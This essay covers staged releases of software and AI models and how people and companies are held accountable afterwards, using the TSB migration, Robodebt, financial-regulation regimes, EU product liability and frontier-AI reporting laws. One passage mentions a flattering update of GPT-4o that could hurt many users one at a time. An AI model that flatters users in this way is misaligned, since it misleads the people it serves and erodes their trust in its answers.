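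Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw or replace their copies. It can remove the weights from its own site and publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the copies they have. The developer also loses control of monitoring and stop conditions, because the model runs on machines it can't see. Releasing the weights to 1% of users first is hardly possible either, because one recipient can pass them on to everyone.

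A developer can still stage the decision to publish a model's weights by first offering the model through its own service for several months. This would reveal many ordinary faults but little about what people could do after removing the model's safeguards, which they can attempt much more freely once they have the weights. Before publishing, the developer has to remove the safeguards itself and measure what the model can do. Because the developer cannot take back published weights, the approver should treat publication as a new release that needs its own evidence, even if the model has been in use for a year.

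### Early users as test subjects

A staged release can look like an experiment on people who never agreed to it. The usual reply is that without stages, everyone would have been exposed to the change at once. Some arithmetic shows how far this reply holds.

Suppose the chatbot has a million users who each ask one question an hour, and a new version gives one harmful answer in 10,000. The company recognises the problem after three harmful answers and then needs an hour to withdraw the version. If all the users have the new version, 100 more people receive harmful answers during that hour, for a total of 103. If only 10,000 users have it, one more person does, for a total of four. Someone who does not know whether they will be in the first group is therefore about 26 times less likely to receive a harmful answer if the release is staged.

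People in the first group are worse off under staging. Four of those 10,000 receive a harmful answer, or one in 2,500, compared with about one in 9,700 if everyone had received the new version together. Their risk is nearly four times as high because the company takes longer to notice the fault and they have the bad version throughout. The objection is therefore partly right, since staging protects most people but exposes a few to more risk.

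This is fair if everyone takes a turn. If each release started with a new random 1% of customers, each customer would expect to be in the first group about once in 100 releases, and nearly all of them would be safer over time. It is much less fair if the company always starts with customers who pay nothing, or with a country where customers would find it hard to sue. The reply also doesn't cover people who share the risk without being customers, such as pedestrians near a driverless car.

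The company could ask for volunteers, but they are likely to be more expert and forgiving than other users, and so less likely to reveal faults that would hurt everyone else. It could also exclude vulnerable people from the first stage, but then a fault that affects only them would first appear in a much larger release. A reasonable compromise is to begin with volunteers, continue with a random group who know they have a new version and can return to the old one, and then include vulnerable users in a small, closely supervised stage before the full release.

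The reply also assumes that the company will release the change anyway. It is a reason to give the new version to 1% of users instead of all of them, but it is not a reason to give it to anyone if another week of running it without showing users the output would have found the fault.

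## Holding people and companies to account after a faulty release

When a faulty release hurts people, investigators have to find out who could have prevented it and what each person knew at the time. The memories of those involved are unreliable because they now know how it turned out. In a 1988 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people judged the same medical decision more harshly when told it had ended badly.

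### What the records have to show

An approver can make the right decision and still release a faulty change. Suppose an approver lets through only changes with a 1% chance of a serious fault, which is below the 2% threshold calculated earlier. After 1,000 such releases, about ten will have failed, although every decision was right. To distinguish these failures from those that followed careless approvals, an investigator needs a record, made before the release, of who approved it, what evidence they had and which objections they had heard.

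Careless approvals that turn out well usually go unnoticed. If carelessness raises the chance of a serious fault from 1% to 3%, and the company investigates only failures, a careless approval has a 3% chance of being examined. If the company also checks the files of a random 10% of its releases, that chance rises to almost 13%.

People who expect an investigation may avoid writing things down. The Australian Public Service Commission, which examined officials' conduct in the Robodebt scheme described below, criticised the use of phrases like "we need to discuss" in emails so that officials could later deny what they knew. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended standards for documenting important decisions. It also recommended that when a department leaves legal advice in draft, it should record within three months that it decided to do so and why.

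### TSB, April 2018

TSB is a British retail bank that separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB arranged to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. TSB moved most of its services during the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. Returning to Lloyds' systems was practically impossible.

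The disruption affected 1.9 million of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and TSB did not resolve all of it until December. The Financial Conduct Authority's notice, *TSB Bank plc* (2022), reports 225,492 complaints and £32.7 million in redress over about a year. According to Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures*, the failure cost the bank £366 million, and the chief executive lost his job over it. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, together fined TSB £48.6 million.

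TSB made one of the most important decisions a few weeks before the move, when it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one of the new platform's two data centres. The two were meant to run at the same time, so that one could carry on if the other failed, and TSB had planned to test them together. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank says that TSB's technology staff considered the decision a purely technical matter with no risk, so they neither documented it nor took it to the committee responsible. After the move, errors in how the two centres worked together caused sessions in the app and on the website to fail.

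TSB's board received a 972-page memo recommending the move, with opinions from the risk and audit departments. Some of those departments' earlier reviews had been narrow or qualified, but nobody seems to have specifically discussed these limits with the board at crucial moments. A memo that long can hide gaps, and a single page listing the planned tests that TSB had dropped would have been more useful than most of it.

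The PRA also took action against Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, who was responsible for the migration programme and the relationship with SABIS. On April 5, SABIS sent Abarca a letter expressing confidence that the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. SABIS relied on 85 outside suppliers and considered four of them critical. It had asked those four for confirmation only the day before, and three had replied. The fourth replied on April 10. Three of the four replies mentioned tasks or tests still to be done.

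On April 17, Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation could be relied on. The board's papers did not include the letter. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS's assurances were partly statements of "good intention or expectations", and Abarca relied on them too heavily. The criticisms in the notice translate into questions that Abarca should have put to SABIS:

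- Which preparations have you finished, and which do you only expect to finish?
- What conditions did each supplier attach to its confirmation, and has it met them?
- Did you check the suppliers' claims or just collect them?
- Services that we moved earlier have had repeated problems. What have you changed since then?
- Can you confirm all of this again, in writing, before the board decides?

Asking the last question would have taken little effort, because SABIS completed the outstanding tests on April 17 and an updated letter could have included results instead of expectations.

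The PRA set the fine at 15% of Abarca's annual income of £777,357, or about £116,600, then reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because Abarca agreed to settle. The PRA did not find that Abarca had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly.

Abarca had real authority, had helped to postpone the move once, and formally owned the risk that it would disrupt the bank, so he was not much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone, who take the blame for systems they hardly control. But other people had missed chances too. In January 2018, TSB's risk department warned the executive committee that keeping to an April date would break with three of the principles the bank had adopted to limit risk. The PRA's notice to the bank describes failures of planning, testing and governance that went well beyond one executive, so the personal fine covers only part of what went wrong.

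### Robodebt, 2015–2019

The Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover past overpayments of benefits. These benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income over longer periods. Robodebt often used *income averaging*, which spreads the total evenly over the period and treats the result as the person's income for each fortnight. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the scheme reduced human investigation of mismatches and calculated overpayments automatically.

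The method fails for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The program spreads the annual income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), it calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight on benefits. It then bills the person for 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although they owe nothing.

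About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Failure of government* (2024). InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Some victims went without food, and some died by suicide.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. But in January 2015, a brief to the human services minister identified a possible need to change the law. The Royal Commission also found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, knew that one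 department had told the other that legislation was necessary.

The proposal that went to Cabinet reversed this position without explanation. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Morrison should have asked why, and "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not doing so. Shorten was a political opponent, but the quoted words are the commission's. Morrison rejected the findings, according to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Who?*. The commission also found that another minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right.

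The government had several more chances to stop. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, explains that the scheme ran in successive versions under different names. By the end of 2016 it had drawn heavy public criticism, yet it continued until November 2019. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the commission's preface, which describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis and says that outside watchdogs did nothing to hinder the scheme.

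Personal consequences came late and were mild. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 of the 16 people referred to it had broken the code of conduct, 97 times in total. Two of the 12, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had headed the Department of Human Services. The Commission found that Campbell had failed to ensure that the department sought legal advice in 2017 and had restarted averaging that August, when she knew or should have known that the debts might be wrong. It did not substantiate an allegation that she had misled Cabinet. It found that Leon had told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain".

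According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*, the four people who still worked in the public service could face sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions, but those who had resigned or retired could not. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former heads of departments.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, saying it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence (The New Daily, *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals*, 2024). It opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. NACC (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services during preparation of the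 Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell.

The public paid most of the cost of Robodebt. The government had expected to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million, less than half of what the scheme cost to run. In June 2026, a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the lack of consequences for those involved "grossly disappointing but not surprising" in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

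It is unclear how much all this has changed later decisions. The NACC made no recommendations because the government had already improved its budget process and its handling of Ombudsman inquiries. But The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) quotes a critic who said that senior officials still stonewall parliamentary questions and mishandle requests for information. Neither view is based on measuring how officials now make decisions. The Royal Commission's most useful proposal for future releases may be that agencies publish the rules their automated systems follow. An outsider who could read Robodebt's averaging rule could have found its flaw with the arithmetic above.

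### Naming the executive in advance

Both TSB and Robodebt required long investigations to establish who was responsible for what. Financial regulators try to assign some of this responsibility beforehand. The US Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls against erroneous orders. Each firm's chief executive must certify once a year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them.

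Having to sign the certificate makes it hard for a chief executive to treat the controls as someone else's responsibility. But the certificate describes the system of controls only once a year, and a firm may release hundreds of changes before the next one. The SEC found the wording of Knight Capital's 2012 certificate defective because it said the firm had processes for complying, not that its controls complied. The SEC fined the firm $12 million, less than 3% of what the faulty release had already cost it, and did not charge the chief executive.

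The UK Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can punish a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules. Parliament meant managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped this requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they had not. Abarca's statement of responsibilities made the regulator's task easier because it left little doubt about who was answerable for SABIS.

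The regime has led to few public penalties. According to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*, Abarca's penalty was the PRA's first for a breach of the senior managers' conduct rules, seven years after the rules began. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, though these may not end in penalties.

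The fine alone can hardly deter anyone. If a manager on Abarca's pay thinks there is a one in ten chance of a similar fine, the expected loss is about £8,000, or 1% of a year's income. A bonus for finishing on time could easily be worth more. Publicity and career damage probably matter more than the fine, and they affect even managers whom the regulator eventually clears.

### Liability for an update

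Product liability gives injured people a claim against the company without requiring them to prove that any executive was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that are placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on the supplier's servers, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

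Suppose an update to the medical chatbot from the earlier examples tells a user with appendicitis to rest at home, and the delay causes a serious injury. The user has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. If the defect came from an update under the company's control, the company cannot defend itself by showing that the chatbot was sound when it first went on sale. The company can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the chatbot needed to stay safe. If another firm substantially modifies the chatbot outside the original maker's control and puts it on the market, that firm is liable as a manufacturer.

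The company usually knows far more about the update than the user does. If the user presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence it holds, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives companies a reason to preserve good approval files, but it also gives a careless company a reason never to create a file that would count against it. However, courts can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult.

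The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that a person does not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would exclude Robodebt's false debts, Knight's trading losses and most of what TSB's customers suffered. A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. Developers often cannot explain why their AI models behave as they do, so courts may have to decide how hard a company should have looked for the defect.

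### Reports on frontier models

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, create some of the record before anything has gone wrong. The three main schemes had reached different stages by early December 2026:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before or at release** | The developer publishes a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Similar published report | The developer sends the EU's AI Office a safety report on a model with systemic risk |
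| **After a serious incident** | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None under the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
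| **Status** | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary way to meet AI Act duties that began in August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Members of Congress have introduced bills, but these remain proposals.

All three schemes let a developer release a model without waiting for permission. They work mainly by committing the company to a statement that others can check later. In California, large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. The Midas Project could therefore accuse OpenAI of breaking the law by not publishing assessments, without having to show that a model had hurt anyone.

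The schemes share two weaknesses. The developer is the first to judge whether a modification is large enough to need a new report, and the rules focus on catastrophic harms. California defines these on much the same scale as OpenAI's framework, so an update like the flattering version of GPT-4o could hurt many people one at a time without counting as catastrophic. Except in the EU, the penalties are also small for companies that spend billions on training.

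### Blameless review and personal sanctions

Many engineering teams investigate failures without punishing anyone. In a *blameless review*, investigators assume that people meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, and look for what allowed the mistake to do harm. Investigators reviewing Knight's release this way would ask why one technician could miss a server without anyone noticing, and would recommend a second check rather than a dismissal. Published accounts like Cloudflare's and Anthropic's follow this approach, and it would be hard to get such detail from engineers who feared for their jobs.

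The case for punishing mistakes depends on how many of them people hide. Suppose staff make 100 serious mistakes a year and report 80 in time to be repaired, leaving 20 unrepaired. If fear of punishment reduces the total to 80 but staff report only half of them, 40 go unrepaired. In this example, punishment reduces the number of unrepaired mistakes only if staff still report more than 75% of their mistakes.

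Reasonable evidence suggests that people are more candid about mistakes when they are protected from punishment. After Denmark changed its law in 2001 to let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment, reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led units, where nurses felt able to discuss mistakes, recorded more drug errors than the others. Most likely, the other units were hiding theirs. The hospital study was small, and neither result shows that candour led to fewer accidents.

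The evidence for personal sanctions is weaker. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the Senior Managers Regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. At TSB, a manager had worked under the regime for two years and still failed to ask the obvious questions.

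Robodebt shows that people also conceal things when they have little reason to fear punishment. The Royal Commission described public servants going to great lengths to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". A promise not to blame anyone would have left that motive in place and protected people who misled the Ombudsman.

An inquiry sometimes has to choose between learning what happened and punishing those responsible. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that it did not refer Withnell and Wilson for prosecution because key admissions they had made to investigators could not be used in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was insufficient. The public got a fuller explanation of what happened, but there was no trial. With companies, the threat of product liability can instead limit what is learned, because lawyers may tell engineers to write less if a court can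 order the company to produce its own candid review. American aviation law deals with this by barring the use of the national accident board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

The two approaches conflict less if they apply to different conduct. An engineer who makes an honest mistake and reports it should not be punished, because the report is more useful to the organisation than finding someone to blame. Anyone who hides a fault, misleads a reviewer or punishes someone for objecting should face sanctions, even if the release does no harm. The Australian Public Service Commission made a similar distinction when it noted that nobody had broken the code merely by having an idea, and that the breaches were in what people did or failed to do afterwards.

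The accountable decision-maker should be held to a stricter standard than the engineers, because an approver who asks no questions can be honestly unaware of problems. Abarca was fined for that kind of failure. Punishing it is fair only if the approver had a real chance to decide properly and the organisation had said beforehand what it expected an approver to check.
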